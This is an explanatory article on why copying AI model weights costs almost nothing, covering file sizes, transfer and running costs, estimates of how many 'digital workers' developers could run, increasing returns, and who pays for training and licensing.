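# Zero marginal cost of copying AI software: deployment, control and legal responsibility

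## What is copied, and why it costs almost nothing

Once a developer has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model, anyone who has the file can copy it for a few dollars, and often less. Economists say that AI software has a marginal cost close to zero, because making one more copy adds almost nothing to what the producer has already spent. But somebody has to build and power every chip, robot and car that runs the software. A program can therefore spread to many places faster than manufacturers could make new machines, with the same skills and faults in each copy. This raises practical and legal questions about who can correct or withdraw the program, and who pays when it does harm.

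### The weights file

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples and, after each batch, adjusts these numbers slightly to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The developer then saves the numbers to a file on disk. The model is that file plus a small amount of code that specifies the order of the arithmetic.

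Using a trained model is called inference. A language model turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through successive layers of multiplication and addition with the weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download. Inference does not change the weights, however many answers the model produces.

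A file's value depends on which numbers it holds, and a better model need not be bigger. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, and the higher score comes from further training. A developer can therefore spend heavily on improving a model without increasing the cost of copying it.

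The size of the file is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. The largest model in the family that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. Developers can shrink a file by storing each number less precisely, a technique called quantization. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one model of 27 billion parameters at 51.8 gibibytes in a 16-bit format and 28.8 in an 8-bit one (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Strictly speaking, the smaller file is a new version and not a copy, because rounding changes the numbers and may slightly change the model's behaviour.

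Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download the weights and run them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that it was the largest open-weight release to date when Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the developer stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format, and the full download is 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive. Customers of a hosted model send requests over a network, while the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. Copying a hosted model's file costs just as little, but only the provider can do it.

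### Copies, instances and bodies

People use "an AI" to mean several things, which causes much of the confusion about control and responsibility. A copy is a duplicate of the weights file, whether or not a computer is running it. An instance is a single run of a copy, with its own inputs and memory, such as one customer's conversation. A body is a physical machine that the software controls, such as a robot or a car.

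The number of copies can differ widely from the number of instances. If a company loads one copy of a model onto a server and a hundred people talk to it at once, there are a hundred instances. They all read the same weights, but each conversation keeps its own record of what the user has typed. A robot may carry a copy in its on-board computer. It may also send camera images to a server and receive commands back, in which case a thousand robots could depend on one copy or a handful. Ending a conversation or scrapping a robot doesn't affect the file on the server. If that file is deleted, a duplicate in another building still exists.

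### Why the same file runs on different chips

Copying software is useful because digital computers are designed to run files produced on other machines. Every processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of the operations it can carry out and the result each must give. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, describes this list as the boundary between software and hardware. Engineers can change the size, speed and layout of the circuits, provided that the operations still work. A program is a sequence of those operations, so any machine that offers them can run it. If two makes of chip have different instruction sets, a compiler translates the program from one to the other.

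Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplication and addition on a very large scale. The chip, or group of chips, needs software that supports the model and enough memory to hold the weights.

A copy of a model file can match the original to the last bit, and this is easy to check. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, keeps a SHA-256 fingerprint of each large file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If a recipient's download gives the same code, the copy is exact for all practical purposes. Identical copies can still produce different answers, because chips may round long sums slightly differently and most services choose partly at random among the likely next tokens.

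In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but in return the same model can run on physically different hardware. He calls such a model immortal. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025, he explained that the model survives even if all its computers are destroyed, as long as its connection strengths (the weights) are stored somewhere.

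The alternative is what Hinton calls mortal computation. An analog chip uses electrical currents to do arithmetic directly, which can take far less power, but no two such chips are manufactured exactly alike. As *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a network that learns on one chip adapts to that chip's irregularities, so its settings will be wrong for any other chip. In Hinton's words, "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge." The same is true of brains. Passing the knowledge on requires training a new device to imitate the old one's outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

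Cheap copying is a property of digital hardware, not of learning machines in general. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a proposal for brain-like learning, says that mortal computation could save substantial energy, but that nobody could simply copy the result to millions of devices. If analog chips of this kind ever became dominant, much of the economics of AI would change, but that is speculative for now. Kleiner points out that mortal computation still lacks a constructive definition, and classifies all contemporary AI as immortal computation.

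### The price of one more copy

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains 8 trillion bits, and a network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can send it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Mistral, a company in Paris, put the weights of a model this size, Mistral Large 4, online on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

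The transfer is also cheap. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, charges $0.02 per gigabyte to move data from its Oregon data centres to those in Virginia, according to its *Amazon S3* price list. Moving the trillion-parameter file would therefore cost $20. The table applies the same two rates to real files.

| Model | Parameters | Weights file | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Transfer at $0.02 per gigabyte |
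|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 8-bit | 27 billion | 31 GB | 25 seconds | $0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | 27 billion | 56 GB | 44 seconds | $1.11 |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion | 758 GB | 10 minutes | $15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | $31 |

Storing the copy costs about as much again each month. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists prices of $12 per terabyte a month for extra public storage and $18 for private storage, so storing Kimi K3 would cost about $19 or $28 a month. In an AWS example, storing 1 terabyte costs about $27 a month.

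These are best cases for speed, since few links run at their full rate for long. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the trillion-parameter file would take about 22 hours. Long transfers also sometimes fail, so Hugging Face advises uploaders to split very large files into pieces of less than 200 gigabytes, but none of this changes the order of magnitude.

Each server that receives the file can also send it to others. If every server with a copy sends it to one more in each round, the number of copies doubles each time. Ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024, and at 800 seconds a round that takes about two and a quarter hours. The transfers would cost around $20,000 in total at the AWS rate, or $20 each. Kimi K3's weights became public on 26 July 2026, and by the next day seven providers were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according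 to Willison.

Training a model costs far more than copying it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* states that the company trained that model, a predecessor of Mistral Large 4, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip rents for $3 an hour and that training took 90 days. The rental would come to about $19 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. The finished model has 675 billion parameters at about one byte each, and sending it from Oregon to Virginia would cost $13.50, less than a millionth of the rental. If the assumed training bill were ten times too high, training would still cost more than 100,000 times as much as sending the copy.

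### Fixed costs and non-rival goods

The $19 million is a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once no matter how many copies follow. The $13.50 is a marginal cost. The illustrative training bill works out to about $19,000 per copy if there are a thousand copies, and $19 per copy if there are a million.

*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019) traces the falling cost of reproducing information back to the magnetic memories of the early 1950s, and cites Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's 1998 work among earlier studies that stressed the lower costs of digital goods. Goldfarb and Tucker write that digital goods are often non-rival because people can replicate them at no cost. Any number of people can use a non-rival good, such as a recipe or a theorem, at the same time without getting in each other's way. A sandwich is rival, because whatever one person eats is no longer there for others.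 The economist Paul Romer made the non-rivalry of ideas central to his theory of economic growth in 1990.

A weights file is non-rival in this sense, because a hospital in Lagos can download Kimi K3 without leaving any less of it for a bank in Oslo.

The owner of a non-rival good can still stop others from using it, either by keeping the file secret, as providers of hosted models do, or by relying on the law. Goldfarb and Tucker describe copyright as a legal means of excluding people from a good that the technology would let everyone share. The Kimi K3 licence is a mild example, requiring some businesses to get permission even though copying the model costs almost nothing. Businesses that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before they use the model commercially.

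Human skill cannot be copied this way. A hospital that employs one excellent radiologist and wants another cannot duplicate the first. The second needs years of study and supervised practice, at about the same expense, and will be a somewhat different radiologist. Existing experts can teach, but that is education in Hinton's slow and painful sense, and it takes hours they could have spent with patients. Physical machines fall in between. A factory saves the cost of designing its second tractor, and mass production lowers the price of later ones, but every tractor still needs its own steel, engine and hours of assembly, whereas another copy of a program needs almost no extra material or labor.

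Running an AI model costs money each time it is used, even though copying the file costs almost nothing. Every answer takes time on a chip, and chip time is a rival good, meaning that capacity used for one request is unavailable for another at the same time. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) says that a trained model can often serve millions of users "at minimal additional cost", which is right about the file but understates the cost of the service. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes both training and operating costs in its model of when firms replace workers with AI. It divides the training cost by the number of deployments, so that each deployment's share shrinks as use grows, and then adds an operating cost for each deployment.

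In symbols, let *F* be the cost of training, *c* the cost of making a copy, *r* the cost of running it for an hour and *h* the number of hours it runs. With *n* copies, the average cost of each is

*F*/*n* + *c* + *rh*.

As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and *c*, the cost of copying, is only a few dollars. The last term, the cost of running the model, does not shrink just because there are more copies. Market prices are consistent with this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that once the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model, the cost of renting chips set a bound on the price of serving it, and no single vendor could dictate that price. Most of the seven providers of Kimi K3 charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, even though anyone could download the model's weights.

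## What it costs to run a copy, and how many can run

The companies that offer Kimi K3 charge mainly for the use of their chips. Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which have a limited amount of very fast memory next to the processor. Before a model can answer, the server must load the weights from disk into this memory, where they stay while the model is in service.

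### What one instance uses

Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, works out what hardware is needed to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. The model has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs about ten of them. Nvidia's newer GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so one copy needs three.

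The chips then produce the answer one token at a time. For each token, they read the weights they need from memory and do the arithmetic. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts, so producing one token for one user means reading about 40 gigabytes. An H100 can read at most 3.35 terabytes a second, and Matsuoka assumes half of that in practice. Because the arithmetic units spend much of this stage waiting for data from memory, Matsuoka measures the cost of inference in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read rather than per calculation.

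Each conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, explains that the weights and the caches share the same scarce fast memory. Ten H100s have 800 gigabytes of it in total, and GLM-5.2's weights leave about 50 gigabytes for the caches of all its users.

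Electricity costs less than many people expect, at about 70 cents an hour for ten H100s. The chips draw 7 kilowatts at full load, and Matsuoka adds 30% for cooling and other overheads. The estimate uses a price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The table uses Matsuoka's assumptions to compare the hourly cost of running one copy on old, paid-off chips with the cost on new chips bought at 2026 prices.

| Cost per hour of one GLM-5.2 copy | Ten H100s, paid off | Three new GB300s |
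|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spread over four years | none | $7.10 |
| Electricity | $0.70 | $0.40 |
| Other operations | $2.50 | $0.80 |
| Total | $3.20 | $8.30 |

### Sharing one copy among many users

A copy that costs eight dollars an hour to run would be expensive for one person's chat, but if 50 people use it at once, each person's share is 16 cents an hour.

Sharing works because a server groups requests into a batch and calculates the next token for all of them in one pass, reading each weight once and using it for every request that needs it. Tom's Hardware, in an article on the InferenceMax benchmark, explains that inference relies on multiplying large tables of numbers, which chips do most efficiently when they process many requests together.

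Different requests to GLM-5.2 need different parameters, so with a large batch the server may have to read all 744 gigabytes on every pass. If 200 users share the pass, that is 3.7 gigabytes each, less than a tenth of the 40 gigabytes a lone user would need. Sharing a pass doesn't reduce the KV cache data read per user, because the chips have to read each user's cache separately. The saving levels off as conversations get longer, and once the memory is full the server can't take more users.

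This sharing slows the service for each user. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives measurements for DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. A system of Nvidia B300 chips serving one user produced 216 tokens a second. A system of B200 chips serving 64 users produced 40 tokens a second for each, or about 2,560 in total. Total output was about twelve times higher with 64 users, but the wait for the first token rose from 0.35 seconds to 4.25. The two tests used different chips, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of sharing.

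An idle server costs nearly as much as a busy one. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from 21 cents to $15.25, depending on how many requests arrived and how fully they occupied the chips. This is a large part of the case for hosted models. A provider with customers in every time zone can keep its servers busy, while a hospital that runs its own copy may leave it idle all night. Matsuoka concludes that running a model in-house isn't automatically cheaper, although an organisation may still do it for privacy or to stay independent of foreign suppliers.

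### Why longer reasoning costs more

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens it uses and the price per token. At Kimi K3's usual price of $15 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs 0.75 cents. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same reply costs about 31 cents, roughly 40 times as much.

Agents use even more tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports, citing OpenRouter data, that agentic work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. One reason is that the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the full record is 100,000 tokens long, but the inputs to all the steps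 total about 2.5 million. The KV cache saves the server from recomputing most of this, but a large cache then occupies fast memory until the task ends.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, asked the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. Epoch AI employees Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model succeeded against six recent versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

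### Spreading the cost of training

Customers mostly pay for work, not for copies of a file. Counted per hour of work, the earlier formula for average cost becomes

*F*/*n* + *c*,

where *F* is still the cost of training, *n* is now the total number of hours that all instances run, and *c* is the cost of running one instance for an hour. The cost of copying the file is too small to matter here.

Suppose that training costs $500 million and running an instance costs $2 an hour.

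| Total hours of work | Training cost per hour | Running cost per hour | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $500 | $2 | $502 |
| 10 million | $50 | $2 | $52 |
| 250 million | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| 1 billion | $0.50 | $2 | $2.50 |
| 10 billion | $0.05 | $2 | $2.05 |

A million hours is about 114 instances running day and night for a year, and a billion hours is about 114,000. Training costs more than running the instances until the total reaches 250 million hours, after which running them costs more. The average cost per hour never falls below $2, however many hours the developer sells. The drop from $502 to nearly $2 is an example of increasing returns, and it favours sellers with many customers. Where the law makes a company pay for harm its system causes, *c* also has to include expected compensation.

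The example treats *F* as a single payment, but developers keep training new models. According to Epoch AI, training costs for frontier models, the most capable of their time, are rising about 3.5-fold a year. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. If *F* were $1.5 billion, each of a billion hours would cost $3.50 instead of $2.50. A developer also has limited time to sell those hours, since customers may move to a better model within months.

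### The objection that marginal cost is not zero

Some people object to the phrase "zero marginal cost" because every answer uses chips and electricity. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. He argues that the expense won't go away, because users share the cost of training but each request has its own inference cost, and harder problems need more inference. According to the same account, Epoch AI accepts the logic but disputes the assumptions, because inference is becoming cheaper so quickly.

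The objection applies to the service but not to the file, which still costs a few dollars to duplicate. If running AI cost nothing, providers would have no reason to charge by the token and would need fewer chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although that includes research and training as well as serving customers.

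The cost of one more request depends on whether the server has room. If it does, the request uses a little more electricity and slightly slows the other users' requests. If the server is full, the operator has to either make the customer wait or load another copy, which for GLM-5.2 means another ten H100s. The marginal cost is therefore close to zero until the operator loads another copy, when it jumps.

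The cost also depends on the period considered. An operator that already owns its chips can cover its immediate costs at a low price. Matsuoka estimates about 5 cents per petabyte for H100s that the owner has paid off, against 17 cents for new GB300s once the purchase price is included. The low figure can't be sustained indefinitely, because chips wear out or become obsolete. Even paid-off chips have an opportunity cost, since their owner could rent them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Owners who used their own chips therefore gave up more rent.

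### How many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in 2025

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to estimate how much work a stock of chips could do. They published the estimate through Epoch AI on 3 October 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5. They call it speculative, but it is useful partly because readers can check each step.

The researchers first estimated from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of it for inference. That gives about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a unit for adding up the computing power of different kinds of chips. Chips seldom reach their maximum speed when they serve a language model, so the researchers assumed that OpenAI's ran at 5% to 30% of it. They calculated that the chips performed about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day.

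To estimate the number of tokens, they guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token. A model needs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily total of operations by these numbers gives very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

As a check, they estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its rate of growth it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Developers using OpenAI's models in their own programs might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. That figure is at least plausible, since Google's models were reportedly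 processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day.

The hardest step was to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work, and Epoch AI did this in two ways.

- **By speed of thought.** People think at around 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
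- **By completed tasks.** METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured GPT-5 on software tasks and timed people on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which makes 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by these numbers gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

The first method assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The second avoids that assumption but relies on software tasks, and other work may need far fewer tokens. GPT-5 can translate a text, for example, using fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take. The researchers combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The article's abstract gives "tens of millions", well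 above the median in its text.

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, often 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. For OpenAI in 2025, that gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch's article describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by its own numbers the gap is about 60 to 70 times. Both estimates depend heavily on what counts as a worker.

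The 7 million figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Many jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of computing, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. In November 2026 Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and still none met the standard it expects of an employee.

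The figure of 7 million digital workers is not a count of copies or instances. To illustrate, if each copy of GPT-5 had needed ten H100s, OpenAI's inference hardware would have held about 48,000 copies, each serving many conversations at once. Most of the chips were already in use, so OpenAI could not have assigned 7 million digital workers to a new project without taking hardware away from ChatGPT's users.

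The same article's cost comparison helps explain why companies would want such workers. A software engineer who spends an hour on a bug might earn $50 to $100. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 would do the same task for $1 to $10. Seven million is more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, but a small fraction of the world's workforce.

### How the estimate has changed since

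OpenAI had far more hardware by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the computing power the leading developers use, both owned and rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
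| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for inference and half for research, including training. If the split was the same in December, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users, 1.8 times the number in the October estimate.

Counting H100-equivalents probably understates the growth, because the unit reflects how fast a chip calculates, while memory often limits inference. Epoch now has an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's inference capacity had grown at the 4.6-fold rate from October 2025, the method of Denain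 and colleagues would give about 32 million digital workers a year later. This is a rough extrapolation, at least as uncertain as their original estimate.

Inference is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, and finds that it fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did the same for 0.04 cents a question.

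The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower average decline, of 5 to 10 times a year. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A company that uses an agent for real work may have to pay for failed attempts and for a person to check the results, and those costs may fall more slowly.

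Multiplying the number of digital workers by 13 every year as well would overstate their growth, because some of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which the capacity figures already include. Users also tend to spend the savings on stronger models and longer tasks. Moving from chat to agents, which use 15 times as many tokens, would cancel out about a year of price cuts.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a more recent projection from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run, counting each continuously running session, or instance, as one agent. With the most capable models of 2026, the hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million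 full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, it could support about 1.9 billion agents at once.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 7 million because they cover the whole industry's projected hardware instead of one company's existing chips. They also count hours without adjusting for the amount or quality of work an agent does in each, so an agent that runs all 168 hours of the week counts as about four employees working 40 hours each. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could limit the hardware available, and that there may not be enough demand for so many agents.

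So far, the shortage has been of computing capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Copying the weights doesn't help if there are no free servers to run them. In the earlier example, the number of copies of a trillion-parameter file could double about every 13 minutes, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter takes about nine months to double. Even that pace may be hard to keep up. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

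## How free copying affects output, prices and competition

A developer that acquires more chips can run more instances of its current model. It can also train a better model, and because copying the new file costs almost nothing, every instance can switch to it. In a March 2025 Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call this property "train once, deploy many" and use it to work out how fast output grows as a developer adds computing power.

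### Why twice the computing can give four times the output

Erdil and Besiroglu write output as a function *f*(*T*, *I*), where *T* is the computation used for training and *I* is the computation used for inference. Output can be any kind of work of a given quality, such as lines of code.

- **Output is proportional to inference.** If training stays fixed, twice as many instances do twice as much work. In symbols, *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*)·*I*, where *g*(*T*) is the output from each unit of inference.
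- **Training can replace inference, and the reverse.** If a developer divides training by some number *x*, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference by *x<sup>c</sup>*. In symbols, *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I*·*x<sup>c</sup>*). Here *c* is an exponent, not a cost.

Engineers already make this trade. They can train a small model for longer than usual until it matches a larger one that costs more to run. They can also spend less on training and have the model reason at length, or generate many answers and pick the best. A tenfold cut in training requires ten times as much inference if *c* is 1, and about three times as much if *c* is 0.5.

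The second assumption holds for any *x*, including *x* = *T*, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I*·*T<sup>c</sup>*). By the first assumption, this equals *g*(1)·*I*·*T<sup>c</sup>*. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I*·*T<sup>c</sup>*.

Doubling both inputs therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2<sup>*c*</sup>, or 2<sup>1+*c*</sup>. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. Output would quadruple if *c* is 1 and rise 2.8-fold if *c* is 0.5.

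Suppose a developer uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training and the same for inference. Doubling inference alone raises the total to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and doubles output. Doubling both raises the total to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, twice the original, and quadruples output.

Human economies have increasing returns too, because a larger economy can support more research, and a new method helps everyone who uses it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the case for increasing returns is stronger for AI, which gains from copying as well as from better methods.

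### What limits the gain

In practice, developers can trade training for inference only within a range of a few orders of magnitude. A model with almost no training will perform poorly however long it reasons. The result still holds despite this limit, as long as training and inference grow at roughly the same rate.

For example, suppose *c* is 1 and the exchange works only while the ratio of training to inference is between 0.1 and 10. A developer starts with 10 units of training and 1 of inference. Running 100 times as many instances raises inference to 100 units and multiplies output by 100. The developer can then get the same output from 100 units of training and 10 of inference. Both inputs are now ten times their starting amounts, output is 100 times its starting level, and the ratio has stayed within the range.

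A firmer limit is that all work requires some minimum computation. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that producing an original token takes at least about one operation. GPT-5 probably used at least 100 billion operations per token. If *c* equals 1, each doubling of training compute halves the inference compute needed for the same work, so it would take about 37 doublings to reach the minimum. For most tasks, the gains would end much sooner, when extra training no longer makes a useful difference.

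The derivation also leaves out prices. A fourfold increase in the output of translations, for example, would lower their price, so income would rise less than fourfold. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 2%, the price has to halve before buyers take the whole amount, and revenue doubles. If each 1% cut raises sales by only 0.5%, the price falls to a sixteenth of its original level and revenue to a quarter.

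Twice as many instances can reasonably be assumed to do twice the work when the jobs are separate, such as answering letters from different customers. This is less likely to hold for a single hard problem. If 50 instances each had an independent 10% chance of solving it, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. But instances of the same model have the same training and tend to try similar ideas. If all 50 make the same attempt, the chance stays at 10%. Real cases fall between these two, and users can raise the chance of success by giving instances different instructions or mixing models.

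Physical work sets another limit. If developing a battery takes four months of design and eight months of laboratory tests, unlimited free copies of design software would cut the project only from twelve months to eight, because the tests have to wait for the battery to age.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a toy economy without such bottlenecks, in which AI systems make computer chips. Let *K* be the number of chips and *q* the share that the economy uses for training. Then

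d*K*/d*t* = (1 − *q*)·*K*·*T<sup>c</sup>* and d*T*/d*t* = *q*·*K*.

More chips allow more training, which makes each chip more productive, so growth speeds up. In the paper's example, *c* is 1, *q* is one half, and both *K* and *T* start at 1. If time runs in years, the stock of chips grows at 50% a year at first. Solving the equations shows that it becomes infinite after about 3.14 years, which is impossible in a real economy. The paper acknowledges that the model is unrealistic. For instance, chips never wear out, and the economy reinvests everything it makes.

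### Who pays for training

Cheap and plentiful output benefits buyers but can leave the developer unable to recover its costs. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) described the rivalry between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which then had the two leading models, as close to Bertrand competition. In the textbook case, sellers of the same product undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. For a hosted model, that price covers only the cost of running it and leaves nothing to pay for training.

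Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, state the condition that a developer has to meet before it is worth training a model. With slightly different symbols, it is

(*p* − *r*)·*U* ≥ *F*,

where *p* is the price per unit of use, *r* the running cost, *U* the total use the developer expects over the model's life and *F* the cost of training. They discount later use, because money that arrives later is worth less.

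In the earlier example, training cost $500 million and running an instance cost $2 an hour. If the developer expects to sell a billion hours, it has to charge at least $2.50 an hour to cover its costs. If a rival is likely to match the model after it has sold 100 million hours, the minimum rises to $7. At a price of $2, the developer never recovers any of the $500 million.

Companies that host somebody else's open-weight model pay for chips and electricity but not for training, so they can make a profit at $2.10 an hour, while the developer needs to charge $2.50.

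The low price lets more customers use the model. At $2.50, a customer willing to pay $2.20 goes without, even though serving that customer would cost only $2. Vipra and Korinek note that once a model exists, distributing its weights for free is most efficient, because an extra user takes nothing from anyone else. But a developer who expects a price of zero may never train the model.

Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, calls this a familiar dilemma for economists, who accept some monopoly profit as the reward for innovation. Martens argues that because AI makes innovation cheaper, developers need less protection than past innovators did, but still need some.

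A developer can also earn its money from its other businesses. Martens gives the examples of Microsoft, which bundles language models with office software, and Meta, which uses them to support its advertising business. This helps explain why a company might give a model away. According to Vipra and Korinek, Meta released weights as part of its strategy for catching up with the leaders. Bundling is harder for a small company with nothing else to sell.

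### How developers exclude people who don't pay

Hosting a model is the simplest way to charge for it, because the provider can cut off anyone who stops paying. The provider can also withdraw a faulty model from all its customers at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both powers over the copies other people run.

Hosting depends on keeping the model's weights secret, and a thief needs only one copy of the file. Trade-secret law can protect valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but it doesn't protect the weights of Kimi K3, which are public.

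Developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI, rely on licences instead. How enforceable these licences are depends partly on whether copyright covers model weights, which is unsettled.

In the United States, copyright protects original works by human authors, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn protection. A training program sets a model's weights automatically, so the file of weights arguably has no human author, however much it cost to produce. The opposing argument is that engineers make enough creative choices about the data, design and goals of training to count as authors. Martens, an economist, writes that intellectual property rights do not apply to language models, but the legal question is open. The code that runs a model is ordinary software, which copyright covers.

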